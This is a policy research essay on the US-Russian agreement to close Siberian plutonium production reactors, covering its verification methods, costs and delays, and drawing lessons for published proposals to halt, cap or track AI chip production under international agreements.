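The reactors' 1.2 tons of plutonium a year would fill about 340 cans. Suppose inspectors tested five of them. If Russia had faked 34 cans, keeping back about 120 kilograms of plutonium, the inspectors would have a 41 percent chance of finding a fake that year. If Russia did the same every year for ten years, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99 percent. But if Russia faked only two cans in a year, enough for one weapon, the chance would be about 3 percent.

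This is less worrying for Russia, because a country with thousands of warheads gains almost nothing from one more, and a diversion large enough to matter would probably show up over time. The same sampling plan would be inadequate for a country trying to build its first bomb. The figures also hold only if the inspectors' instrument can recognize a fake. An inspector who measures only the amount of radiation would miss any fake that was radioactive enough.

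### The checks for converted reactors

The 1997 agreement had a third set of checks, which was to apply to the Siberian reactors after they were converted. The governments abandoned the conversion, so these checks were never used. They are still interesting as a design for monitoring a plant that keeps running but must not make a particular product.

According to the White House fact sheet, American monitors would have measured random samples of fresh fuel to check that it was the agreed type. They would also have installed devices where the fuel came out, to detect any discharge outside the agreed schedule. The samples might have revealed that operators were loading natural uranium instead of the agreed fuel, and the devices would have recorded any fuel they pulled out early to get weapon-grade plutonium.

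Russia would also have declared each year how much highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons had gone into the new fuel, and what it planned to do with any uranium it recovered afterward.

The design has the same sampling problem as the plutonium stores. An operator who slipped a few natural-uranium slugs in among thousands of permitted ones would have had a fair chance of escaping notice. But those slugs would have produced little plutonium, and the operator would still have had to remove them on the agreed schedule or explain the extra discharge. The design looks strong, but inspectors never had to use it in a running reactor with an uncooperative crew.

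### What satellites can see

A reactor cannot make plutonium without also making heat. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* gives a rule of thumb that a production reactor releases about one megawatt-day of heat, or one megawatt for a full day, for each gram of plutonium it makes. Producing 1.2 tons a year therefore releases more than 3,000 megawatts of heat on average. Some of that heat can warm apartments, but most of it has to go into the air or a river, especially in summer.

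*Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) examined whether anyone with access to commercial images could tell if a reactor was operating. Commercial satellites that could distinguish objects about a meter across were then very new, so the study used declassified photographs from Corona, an American spy satellite program of the 1960s and early 1970s, to show what the new satellites could detect. At one-meter resolution, vapor is visible inside large cooling towers and drifting downwind from them.

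Reactors that discharge their heat into water need a different method. Zhang and von Hippel cite earlier work showing that Landsat-5, an American earth-observation satellite, could detect warm water flowing from reactors into lakes and rivers. Its thermal sensor was much coarser, with pixels about 120 meters across, but a plume of warm water can be far larger than that. The study also found that the sensor could detect the warm roofs of large gaseous-diffusion plants, an older type of uranium-enrichment plant that uses a lot of energy.

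Satellites can therefore cover much of the gap between annual visits. A big reactor could run for months undetected only if no satellite image taken on a clear day showed a plume or warm water. A reactor built underground, as at Zheleznogorsk, is hidden from view but still has to release its heat.

The method works less well for small reactors. By the same rule of thumb, a reactor producing only about 11 megawatts of heat can make 4 kilograms of plutonium a year. Clouds can block the view, and vapor is harder to see in warm, dry weather. An image also captures only one moment, so a missing plume may mean that the reactor was down for maintenance that day. Zhang and von Hippel conclude only that satellite images could increase confidence in a government's declaration that its reactors had stopped.

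Inspectors also can't tell the grade of the plutonium from a reactor's heat. From above, a converted reactor would have looked much like an unconverted one, which is why the agreement relied on fuel samples and discharge monitors. Monitoring the heat from fabs would probably have the same limitation. A closed fab should draw much less power and need much less cooling, but a fab that has switched from AI accelerators to phone processors would still run at full load.

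### The reactors and the agreement today

Nuclear Engineering International's *Decommissioning plutonium reactors* reports that all the reactors at Hanford, Savannah River, Seversk and Zheleznogorsk have closed and are at various stages of decommissioning. Zheleznogorsk's ADE-2 was the last of the 27 to stop, in 2010. At Seversk, crews finished entombing the EI-2 reactor in 2015, filling the spaces in and around it with a clay-based mixture.

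The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* described most of the monitored reactors as decommissioned, which seems to conflict with a later report of work still under way. This may be because "decommissioned" has two meanings. An arms inspector considers the work finished once the reactor can't run again, but the people responsible for the site can need decades more to deal with the radioactive core.

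It is harder to establish how well the agreement itself has survived. The State Department appointed a new American co-chair of the joint commission in December 2012, 15 years after the signing. By the end of 2014, Russia had moved all of the roughly 10 tons of monitored plutonium at Seversk to another storage site, probably at Zheleznogorsk. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia removed weapon-grade plutonium from Seversk* (2015) reports that an American inspection team visited Seversk in April 2015 and confirmed that the plutonium was gone.

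That visit came a year after Russia annexed Crimea, when US-Russian relations were already very bad, so the monitoring continued through at least the first part of the breakdown. However, the inspection was meant only to check that plutonium had left one store. To confirm that all of it had arrived at the next, the inspectors would have needed to check the cans there.

The visit is also no evidence about the years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Nuclear inspections under New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range weapons, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so we can't assume that visits under the 1997 agreement continued. The reactors are less of a concern, because visits matter less the more thoroughly a reactor has been taken apart. But visits to the stored plutonium still matter, because it remains usable in weapons for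 thousands of years.

A separate agreement, the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, was supposed to deal with that problem. The United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tons of weapon plutonium, either by using it as reactor fuel or by immobilizing it with radioactive waste. The United States later gave up on its fuel plant and decided to dilute and bury its plutonium, and Russia objected. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025.

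Neither step ended the 1997 agreement, which covers different obligations. But NNSA had planned to keep track of the new Siberian plutonium until it moved into a "disposition regime", and the most obvious candidate for one no longer exists. The United States now has a Russian promise to keep this plutonium out of weapons indefinitely, and only continued access to the stores could show whether Russia is honoring that promise.

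### How North Korea restarted its reactor

The Yongbyon reactor is a better test of seals, because North Korea wanted the plutonium. Like the Siberian reactors, it uses natural uranium in a graphite core, but it is much smaller, producing about 20 to 25 megawatts of heat.

In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant next to it in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The IAEA put seals and cameras on the equipment and kept inspectors at the site, which was much closer monitoring than the annual visits between the United States and Russia. North Korea kept the reactor off for eight years.

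In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. In December, North Korean workers removed the seals and blocked the cameras, and the government expelled the inspectors. The reactor was running again about two months later, by the end of February 2003.

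The seals and cameras worked, since the world knew within days that the freeze was over. But a warning is useful only if someone can act on it in time, and nobody stopped the restart. The inspectors at Yongbyon also could not have found an enrichment program elsewhere in the country. And the freeze had left about 8,000 used fuel rods at the site, which North Korea could reprocess without waiting for the reactor to make new plutonium.

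In July 2007 the IAEA confirmed that North Korea had shut down the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory at Yongbyon, and two unfinished reactors, one of them at another site. According to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, inspectors photographed the facilities and installed surveillance equipment, and they put radiation monitors at the reactor and reprocessing plant. North Korea agreed to let them go anywhere in the plants.

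This time technicians also began disabling the reactor by removing fuel and cutting pipes in the cooling system, and in June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras. The talks later collapsed, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again. It left the reactor off for another four years. In April 2013 it announced that it would restart the reactor, and by the end of August steam was coming from the site. The engineers appear to have connected the reactor to a new pumping station on the river instead of rebuilding the tower. The reactor has run on and off since then.

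A stoppage in Siberia was much shorter. On April 2, 2008, a transformer failure stopped ADE-4, one of the two reactors still running at Seversk. The operators had it running again the next day, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit.

| Reactor | Condition before the restart | Time idle | Time needed to restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADE-4, 2008 | Fueled and staffed, with a failed transformer | 1 day | 1 day |
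| Yongbyon, 2003 | Frozen under seals and cameras | About 8 years | About 2 months after workers removed the seals |
| Yongbyon, 2013 | Partly disabled, with no cooling tower | About 6 years | About 5 months after the announcement |

These figures are rough. North Korea may have begun the repairs before it announced them in 2013, in which case five months is too short. The figures also cover only the time until the reactor ran. At 20 to 25 megawatts, it would take about half a year of operation to make 4 kilograms of plutonium, and the fuel would then have to cool before the operators could reprocess it.

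Still, the restart times fall in roughly the expected order, and the differences are fairly small. Partly disabling the reactor seems to have delayed a restart by a few extra months at most. The cooling tower was the most visible part of the plant, and its destruction looked dramatic on television, but the engineers could replace it with pumps and pipes. The reactor core and the people who knew how to run it were still there.

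South Africa went further with the enrichment plant that had made the uranium for its bombs. It shut the plant in 1990, and by September 1992 the IAEA could report that the units that had produced the most highly enriched uranium were dismantled and gone. To resume that production, South Africa would have had to build new units rather than just break a seal.

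## Why three reactors kept running until 2008 and 2010

The last three Siberian reactors ran seven to nine years past the end-2000 deadline in the 1997 agreement. Russia would not shut them down until the cities around them had another source of heat, and for most of the 1990s the two governments pursued cheap solutions that never worked. The United States then paid for two coal-fired plants, at roughly the price it had refused to pay in 1994. In the meantime, the reactors produced up to 9.6 tons of weapon-grade plutonium that neither country needed.

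### What the cities depended on

Seversk and Zheleznogorsk got most of their heat and electricity from the reactors. Russia's nuclear safety regulator, Gosatomnadzor (GAN), told GAO that because of the Siberian winters it would renew the reactors' licenses every year unless there was a "calamity".

One of the Seversk reactors had a burst coolant pipe in 1966 and later a partial meltdown, and in 1999 an accident threw spent fuel onto the top of it. None of the three reactors had a containment building. Von Hippel and Bunn explain that losing the cooling water could speed up the chain reaction instead of stopping it, as at Chernobyl. If more than a few of the thin aluminum channel liners broke, water would reach the hot graphite and the steam could blow off the reactor's 2,000-ton lid.

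The reactors were also old. Their operators told GAO that the design life was 20 years, and all three had run for about 40. Officials in Moscow said the reactors had to stop by 2010. Managers at Seversk thought repairs and upgrades could keep them running until 2014, and the US Energy Department had documents suggesting 2024. The date affected what the United States was getting for its money. If the reactors had to stop by 2010, Russia would soon have needed another source of heat anyway.

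### A $25 million idea

The first plan for replacing the reactors' heat seemed inexpensive. In the fall of 1993, Evgeny Velikhov, director of the Kurchatov Institute, brought it to von Hippel, who was then working at the White House. A Russian maker of bomber engines would retool to build gas turbines, at a cost of about $25 million. Velikhov expected Gazprom, the national gas company, to pay for installing them because it wanted to sell electricity.

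At a meeting in March 1994, it emerged that Gazprom wanted the United States to buy the turbines and build new pipelines to Tomsk, for about $360 million. Zheleznogorsk had no gas option, and finishing the half-built coal plant nearby would cost about another $300 million. The United States would not pay almost $700 million for both projects. Core conversion looked much cheaper, with an American share of $80 million.

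### How core conversion was supposed to work

Conversion meant replacing the reactors' natural uranium metal fuel with particles of enriched uranium dioxide embedded in aluminum. The new fuel would be durable enough to store, so Russia would no longer have to reprocess it. It would also produce far less plutonium.

Plutonium comes from uranium-238, and natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. In fuel enriched to 20 percent uranium-235, the ratio is four to one. Weapon-grade uranium, about 90 percent uranium-235, has one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235.

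However, the uranium-238 in the old fuel also absorbed many neutrons, so the new core needed another absorber. The designers chose erbium, a rare-earth metal. Its isotope erbium-167 absorbs more neutrons as the core gets hotter, which would help slow the reaction if the reactor overheated. The project would also add emergency cooling systems, which the reactors lacked. Supporters argued that conversion would make the reactors safer, which was probably true, but they would still have been 1960s reactors with no containment.

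### The dispute over weapon-grade fuel

The Russian project managers wanted to use weapon-grade uranium in the new fuel because they expected the regulator to license a proven fuel faster. Each reactor already used weapon-grade uranium in 100 of its 2,700 channels to raise the power in the outer parts of the core.

Some American officials preferred fuel made from uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, because weapon-grade uranium is easier than plutonium to turn into a bomb. The builders of the Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and they were so sure it would work that they never tested it. Plutonium requires a much more difficult design that crushes the metal with explosives. Under the Russian plan, factories would have made hundreds of thousands of pocket-sized pieces of weapon-grade fuel every year and shipped them hundreds of miles. Von Hippel and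 Bunn thought this would be worse than the plutonium production it was meant to end. Perry also reports the objection that the uranium left in the used fuel would give Russia a reason to keep reprocessing.

In 1996 the US agencies agreed to develop both fuels, but the Pentagon's project managers quietly dropped the less enriched one. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which was working on the design, then argued that switching to the less enriched fuel would cause a two-year delay or cost $60 million more, and would add $40 million to fuel costs over eight years. Von Hippel and Bunn struggled to get a copy of this analysis and disputed it. A group at Argonne National Laboratory, which had been converting research reactors to less enriched fuel since 1978, found no significant extra cost.

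Under a 1999 compromise, the reactors would start with weapon-grade fuel, and the governments would consider a second conversion once the other fuel was ready. Russia would probably have had little reason to carry out a second conversion after the United States had paid for the first.

The project's managers eventually adopted the less enriched fuel, which the Russian chief designer said would be far cheaper. Von Hippel and Bunn were parties to this dispute and so are not neutral, but the managers' change of mind is good evidence that the two men were right about the fuel.

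### Why conversion failed

Licensing was one problem. Russian law required the converted reactors to get safety licenses from GAN because they would serve a purely civilian purpose. GAN's key official, Alexander Dmitriev, had once been responsible for operating the two Seversk reactors. He required all three reactors to run at less than 80 percent of their previous power until GAN had a thorough safety analysis.

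Dmitriev also objected to the new core. The designers planned to put the erbium absorbers between the fuel pieces in each channel, which would make the power uneven along the channel, with intense hot spots in the middle of the fuel sections. The effect was extremely difficult to model. Dmitriev published his concerns in 1998, but the leader of the American laboratory's team dismissed them in print and continued the work. In September 1999 Dmitriev complained to both US departments that the safety analyses he was getting were inadequate.

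The designers later replaced the core with one that GAN supported. The new core used ring-shaped fuel pieces, with absorber rods running through the holes, so that water could cool the fuel from inside and outside. This solved the problem Dmitriev had raised, but it meant starting the licensing process almost from scratch.

The schedule was so tight that, to finish by the end of 2000, the project had to order equipment while engineers were still designing the core. The 1996 fight between the Energy and Defense Departments had already delayed funding by nearly a year, and von Hippel and Bunn say it also seriously damaged relations with Minatom. Perry reports that Mikhailov, the head of Minatom, had wanted the Energy Department and its laboratory to stay in charge.

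The estimated total cost then roughly doubled from $160 million, and after the Russian economy crashed in August 1998, the Russian government said it could no longer pay its half. Together, these changes raised the US cost from $80 million to $335 million by the end of 1999.

An unnamed official quoted in *New US Budget Dumps Conversion of Russian Plutonium Reactors* (Digges 2002) called the program "mismanaged" and said that the original estimate had left out about $100 million for the new fuel. The official mostly blamed the Russians for failing to produce a good feasibility study, while von Hippel and Bunn mostly blame the Pentagon and the American laboratory. Both could be right, because the United States was paying for a design that depended on Russian cost figures, and its managers kept outside experts from checking the work.

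By then conversion made little sense for Minatom either. The ministry could end up with converted reactors that had only a few years left to run, no money for another source of heat, and no American interest in helping. In the winter of 1999–2000, Minatom surprised Washington by proposing to drop conversion and spend the money on coal- and oil-fired plants, an option it had opposed for years. According to GAO, the United States spent about $42.5 million on conversion and related studies between 1994 and 2001.

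### Building the coal plants

Minatom said the fossil-fuel plants would cost no more than the $335 million now needed for conversion. Part of the saving came from telling the city of Tomsk to find its own replacement for the reactor heat it had been buying. The nuclear cities ruled out gas because they didn't want to depend on Gazprom, which tended to cut off customers who didn't pay.

The two governments agreed in principle on the fossil-fuel option for Seversk in September 2000, but construction there did not start until December 2004. Congress caused some of this delay by barring the Pentagon from paying for fossil-fuel plants without giving the Energy Department any money to do so. The Energy Department took over in December 2002, and the Pentagon did not finish transferring the funds until May 2003, according to *Elimination of Weapons-Grade Plutonium Production Program*, a review by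 the White House budget office.

The plan for Seversk was to refurbish a coal plant from 1953. Contractors would replace one boiler, upgrade the 12 others and install three new turbine-generators. The governments decided that Zheleznogorsk needed a new coal plant, although a study by the Moscow Center for Energy Efficiency had found that refurbishing and expanding the city's existing plants might be enough.

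GAO counted 17 American and Russian organizations in the program, not including most of the Russian subcontractors. A local power utility, Minatom and the operator of the Zheleznogorsk reactor spent nine months arguing over the value of the land for the new plant. The main Russian contractor, Rosatomstroi, was founded only in 2002 and had eight people working on the program in September 2003. It had to report to two American firms, one for each plant, which used different management systems. The Americans complained about the time they spent teaching Rosatomstroi project management.

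The White House budget office reviewed the program in 2005 and rated it "Effective" overall. But it gave the program's design a lower score because success depended on the Russian government, which the program office could not control. The main protection was that contractors would pay for work in Russia only after inspecting it.

### What the auditors found in 2004

GAO published its audit in June 2004, before construction began. It concluded that the final shutdown was uncertain.

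Its most damaging evidence concerned plutonium production in the years before closure. In July 2003 American and Russian officials had identified three ways to reduce it:

- Stop the reactors for longer during summer maintenance.
- Shut one Seversk reactor once work on the coal plant reached an agreed stage.
- Shut the Zheleznogorsk reactor as soon as the unfinished coal plant could heat the city.

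Together, these measures could have cut production by up to 25 percent, or about a third of a ton a year. The State Department had found $380,000 for a study, and the longer summer stops could have begun in 2004. Reactor officials at Zheleznogorsk told GAO that this was the easiest of the three options. But in November 2003 Minatom wrote that it did not "find it worthwhile to waste efforts" on reducing production before the shutdown, and asked the Americans to concentrate on finishing the plants.

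A month later Minatom asked for a study of closing one Seversk reactor early, so it had not rejected the whole idea, only the part that could start soonest.

The American-funded safety upgrades also failed to go ahead. The Energy Department had set aside $21 million for 28 projects, such as replacing aging backup batteries and improving fire protection. It chose them from a Russian list of 40 and turned down some that might have extended the reactors' lives, including better coolant pipes. The two governments then could not agree on how much personal information American workers had to give Russian security officials before entering the reactor sites. In February 2004 Minatom refused the help and said it would make its own improvements, which American officials doubted would be as thorough.

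Jobs were a third problem. In July 2002 a senior Minatom official predicted that closure would eliminate 5,000 to 7,000 jobs at Zheleznogorsk and 5,000 to 6,000 at Seversk. Officials in both cities told GAO that finding new work for these employees was their highest priority. American job programs spent about $17.5 million at Zheleznogorsk from 1999 to 2003 but only $1.2 million at Seversk, and the largest program stopped funding new projects in September 2003 because of a dispute over legal liability. The Energy Department had no plan to coordinate these programs with the closures. GAO worried that Russia would keep the reactors running to protect jobs, or that unemployed specialists would sell what they knew.

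GAO also criticized the decision to have the United States pay for everything. Russia would design, build and own the plants but had little reason to keep costs down. American officials replied that they had not asked for Russian money because it might not arrive on time.

Finally, GAO thought the 2003 agreement was too vague. It did not list the steps for shutting down a reactor or define when a coal plant counted as finished. Two earlier Pentagon projects had gone wrong under agreements that did not require Russia to supply the material involved. The Pentagon spent $96 million on a plant to destroy Russian missile fuel before learning that Russia had used the fuel in its space program. It also spent $372.8 million on containers and a storage site for nuclear material at Mayak, and Russia then decided to use only a quarter of the space.

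### The State Department's reply

The State Department accepted all of GAO's recommendations except one, but strongly disputed the conclusion that the shutdown was at risk. It said Russia had rejected the summer stops and the safety work because both would have brought Americans into secret, operating reactors. GAO correctly answered that Minatom's letter had not mentioned security, but the ministry may have preferred not to put that reason in writing.

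The department argued mainly that Russia had incentives to keep the agreement. Russia did not need the plutonium, would suffer most from an accident, and would struggle to pay for replacement plants alone. Breaking the agreement would also endanger about $1 billion a year in other American aid. The department also said that both governments had deliberately chosen ambitious closing dates and had always expected to revise them.

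The department said Russian contributions to similar projects had always been late or smaller than promised, so relying on them would delay the shutdown. It considered speed more important than sharing the costs more fairly. It also rejected the idea that job losses threatened the program, because Russia had signed the agreement knowing that closing the reactors would put people out of work.

The State Department was right about the outcome, since Russia closed all three reactors ahead of the revised dates. The vague paperwork doesn't seem to have mattered much. A joint working group to match the construction and shutdown schedules first met formally in December 2006. A year later, the governments had still not approved the construction schedule, but the first reactor closed four months later. GAO was right that the plants would cost much more than first estimated, although it is hard to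 tell how much of the increase a Russian contribution would have prevented.

### What the plants cost

The Energy Department's first estimate, in April 2003, was $466 million, with about $172 million for Seversk and $295 million for Zheleznogorsk. It relied on Russian projections from 2000 and 2001 that the department had not checked, and it left out the cost of the main American and Russian contractors. Russian inflation and wages then rose faster than expected, and the design for Seversk, which was thought to be well advanced, turned out to be largely incomplete. By 2004 officials thought the total could reach $1 billion.

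Sources disagree about the final US contribution. The Arms Control Association wrote in 2008 that the United States had donated $926 million. Fox News reported the same amount as a commitment, which is more plausible because the Zheleznogorsk plant was still unfinished and NNSA later requested another $24.5 million as the last installment. In 2010 Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* put the US contribution to the two plants at $728 million. The $926 million was probably the budget for the whole program and the $728 million the money that went into the plants, but the reports don't break down either figure.

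NNSA announced a $285 million contract for Seversk in *U.S. Signs Contract As Part of Effort to Permanently Shut Down Plutonium* (2004), and an NNSA official gave the same figure in 2008. If Interfax's total is right, Zheleznogorsk cost the remaining $443 million or so. Both plants would then have cost at least 50% more than the 2003 estimate.

| Date | What the figure covered | Cost to the United States |
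| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | Gas turbines and pipelines for Tomsk, coal plant near Zheleznogorsk | Almost $700 million |
| 1995 | Half the cost of core conversion | $80 million |
| End of 1999 | The full cost of core conversion | $335 million |
| 2003 | Two coal plants, without the main contractors | $466 million |
| 2004 | Two coal plants, high forecast | Up to $1 billion |
| 2008 | Total American commitment | $926 million |
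| 2010 | American money for the two plants | $728 million |

Other countries contributed much less. The program had hoped to raise $100 million abroad in 2005 and 2006. Bellona's *Russia set to shut down plutonium production reactor Sunday, US officials say* (2008) reported about $30 million from Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Most of it came from Britain. The UK government's *Global Threat Reduction Programme* lists the British contribution as £11 million, and an NNSA announcement lists it as $20 million. Canada pledged 9 million Canadian dollars, or about $7 million, according to Digges (2005).

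### The closures

The first reactor to close was ADE-4 at Seversk. A new boiler had replaced the heat it supplied around January 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *One plutonium producer closed, another in June*, and operators shut the reactor down on April 20. They closed its neighbor, ADE-5, on June 5, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia ends plutonium production in Seversk* (2008). Minatom had raised the possibility in 2003 of closing one Seversk reactor early, but ADE-4 closed only about six weeks before ADE-5.

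ADE-2 at Zheleznogorsk stopped on May 31, 2009, officially for maintenance. IPFM's *Plutonium production reactor in Zheleznogorsk shut down* (2009) noted that operators could restart it in September if the new coal plant was not ready. It must have run again, because Russia did not shut it down permanently until April 15, 2010. The agreed deadline was December 2010, and IPFM's *U.S. assistance in securing fissile materials in Russia* (2010) mentions a high-level Russian commitment to stop in July, so the shutdown came before both dates.

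### How much plutonium the delay produced

The White House budget office put production at 0.4 tons per reactor per year. After the end-2000 deadline, ADE-4 remained in service for 7.3 years, ADE-5 for 7.4 and ADE-2 for 9.3, which adds up to 24 reactor-years:

24 reactor-years × 0.4 tons = 9.6 tons

GAO equated 1.2 tons with about 300 weapons, so 9.6 tons would be enough for about 2,400. This is an upper estimate because it does not allow for long stoppages, such as the one at ADE-2 in 2009. It also uses complete closure as the baseline. If conversion had worked on time, the reactors would still have made a little plutonium, though not of weapon grade.

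At 0.4 tons a year each, the three reactors would have made 18 tons between the start of 1994 and their closures. This is consistent with the International Panel on Fissile Materials' total of 18 tons after 1994. The split between the sites fits less well, with 10 tons at Seversk and 8 at Zheleznogorsk, where a single reactor should have made about 6.5. That reactor may have made more per year than either of the other two. But recalculating with a separate rate for each site still gives nearly 10 tons after 2000.

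The governments' 1997 estimate was 4.5 to 9 tons. The upper figure matches six years of production, from 1995 through 2000, at Perry's rate of 1.5 tons a year. The actual total was twice the upper figure, almost entirely because production continued after the deadline.

The extra plutonium made little difference to Russia's military. The 9.6 tons added about 8 percent to a weapons stockpile of around 125 or 130 tons, and Russia had promised not to use the new plutonium in weapons. The added production was a bigger setback for disposal. Russia had agreed in 2000 to get rid of 34 tons of weapon plutonium, and the late reactors produced more than a quarter as much new plutonium.

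### Did Russia gain by waiting?

Russia came out ahead. In 1997 it was supposed to pay half the cost of converting three old reactors. By 2010 it had a refurbished coal plant and a new one, mostly at American expense. The reactors had also stopped at about the time officials in Moscow thought they would have to stop anyway. Someone could cite this as a strong example of conditional closure rewarding delay.

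There is also some evidence that Minatom delayed on purpose. Digges reported in 2002 that the ministry had stalled as the 2000 deadline approached because closing the reprocessing plants would eliminate jobs. Its refusal to shut the reactors down for longer in summer is stronger evidence, since the cities' need for winter heat can't explain it. Secrecy concerns can explain it, but a ministry that badly wanted to end plutonium production would probably have found a way around them.

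However, the need for heat was real. According to Interfax, two of the three reactors at Zheleznogorsk made only plutonium, and Russia shut both in 1992. The third, under the same mountain, also heated the city and ran for another 18 years. At Seversk, ADE-4 closed about three months after a boiler replaced the heat it supplied. If Minatom had mainly wanted to keep the reactors going, it could have found reasons to wait longer.

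The size of each delay also suggests that deliberate stalling was not the main cause. The Seversk reactors closed about five years after the 2003 agreement was signed, and the Zheleznogorsk reactor closed after about seven. If the governments had signed the same deal in September 1997 and moved at the same pace, all three reactors would have closed five and a half years earlier, and Russia would have made about 6.6 tons less plutonium. The interim cuts that Minatom refused would have reduced production by little more than a ton before the Seversk closures, even if all three had started in mid-2004.

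Most of the avoidable plutonium came from choosing conversion and sticking with it for too long. Washington chose it because it was cheap, and Russia's economic crisis, the safety regulator's objections and poor American management all contributed to its failure. A quicker deal in 1997 might have run into the same economic crisis, so the 6.6-ton figure is rough. But it is hard to see how the reactors could have closed before the cities had another source of heat.

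A fab's owner could similarly insist on running until someone else could supply its phone and PC chips. But a fab can switch products, so negotiators could require it to stop making accelerators on the first day, while the replacement capacity was still under construction. The 2003 agreement left interim cuts for later, and by then the United States had already promised to pay for the plants.

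## Published proposals for halting or limiting AI chip production

Several research groups have drafted plans for an international agreement on AI, but few would limit how many chips the world makes. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of the plans and found production caps in only two. Most of the others would leave the fabs running and track the chips. Which approach makes more sense depends on how much a halt would achieve when about 20 million accelerators already exist, and on how far developers could improve AI without new ones.

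### Plans to stop or cap production

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes the simplest plan, a worldwide Chip Production Moratorium under which nobody would make new AI chips. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Inspectors would only have to confirm that production had stopped, not find out what anyone was computing. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could easily check this for themselves, using satellite images and electricity monitoring.

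They rated how ready the world is to use each measure that involves fabs:

| Measure | Technical readiness |
| --- | --- |
| Confirm that a fab has shut down | High |
| Watch for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Restrict equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspect running fabs | Medium |
| Check that new chips contain built-in controls | Low |

A "high" rating means that no technical obstacle remains, and a "low" rating means that no working prototype exists. The ratings are preliminary, and Scher was earlier more optimistic about inspecting running fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated such inspections as highly feasible within a year, using inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits.

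The lower rating for running fabs seems more realistic, because American monitors had a much harder time checking Russia's new plutonium than its shut-down reactors.

The moratorium gets only two paragraphs in a short workshop paper, which leaves out many details, including which fabs would stop. Barnett and colleagues wrote of "dozens" of advanced fabs, while Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 that make cutting-edge AI chips. A later MIRI paper put the number of plants behind most AI chips at two or three. These figures probably differ because they count different things. A moratorium on every fab that could make accelerators would close far more plants than one on the fabs that make them now.

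That later paper contains a complete draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagine a coalition led by the United States and China that bans the largest training runs and moves existing AI chips into monitored data centers. Fabs would keep working, under these rules:

- An international technical body would monitor the production of processors, high-bandwidth memory and finished accelerators, and follow each new chip to a declared data center.
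- Any plant where this tracking was impossible would stop making AI chips until the body had acceptable measures in place.
- The treaty's governing council could cap annual production, so that no country could build up a large surplus and then leave. The cap would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth.
- If an owner closed or repurposed a plant, the body would oversee the process and then stop monitoring.

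The last rule makes sense for a plant that has lost its machines, but less for a repurposed fab, whose owner could load the old masks again after the inspectors left. For a repurposed fab, it would be safer to use the IAEA's test for nuclear plants, which is whether the essential equipment is gone.

The treaty would also restrict research on better AI chips and better ways of making them, so the fabs would keep running but their technology would hardly advance. If tracking proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on all new AI chips. Under a ban, inspectors would still have to check that the fabs had closed or were making only other chips.

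*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is the second plan with production caps. Governments would divide a global quota among the producing countries, license their chipmakers, and adjust the quota as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. Chipmakers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare it with factory output and shipping records. A company that broke the rules could lose its license or its access to equipment.

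Al Ramiah and colleagues modeled the quotas partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual limits on making controlled drugs and partly on OPEC's oil production quotas. A single government sets the drug limits and can prosecute the companies it regulates. An international chip quota would be more like OPEC's quotas, which depend on members' cooperation.

None of these plans uses the 1997 agreement as a model. As precedents for monitoring production, Scher and colleagues cite the gate inspections at former missile plants, the IAEA's safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. These are reasonable choices, but the Siberian reactors would have drawn more attention to the question of who replaces the other things a plant supplies and who pays, which these plans cover only briefly.

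### The case for tracking chips instead

People who would leave the fabs running argue that the danger lies in what developers do with chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a study led by RAND Corporation researchers, sets out this view in the most detail. Governments would agree on rules about AI models, such as a ban on releasing a model widely until tests had shown that it would not help people build weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would then check that declared uses of large numbers of chips followed the rules and that nobody was using large numbers of chips in secret.

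The study describes six ways to do this, each of which could eventually work without the others:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues think that if a government could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need blunter measures such as banning sales to whole countries, and chipmakers could earn more without a loss of security.

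Most of the technology isn't ready. The study concludes that cheats could probably get around the chip features, data taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence sooner, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) reviewed agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests, but not the 1997 reactor agreement. For each type of agreement, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failures. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Most notably, an IAEA system that focused on declared plants repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder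 than the checks governments had already managed for nuclear weapons. But Baker thought governments would accept less cost and intrusion for AI because they saw it as less urgent.

Scher and colleagues, who include all three people who proposed the moratorium, also chose to keep the fabs open in the full treaty they wrote. They reasoned that new chips would be valuable for safe uses and that inspectors could track them. If the supply chain and existing chips were dismantled, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would be a big advantage, but they did not think it clearly outweighed the drawbacks.

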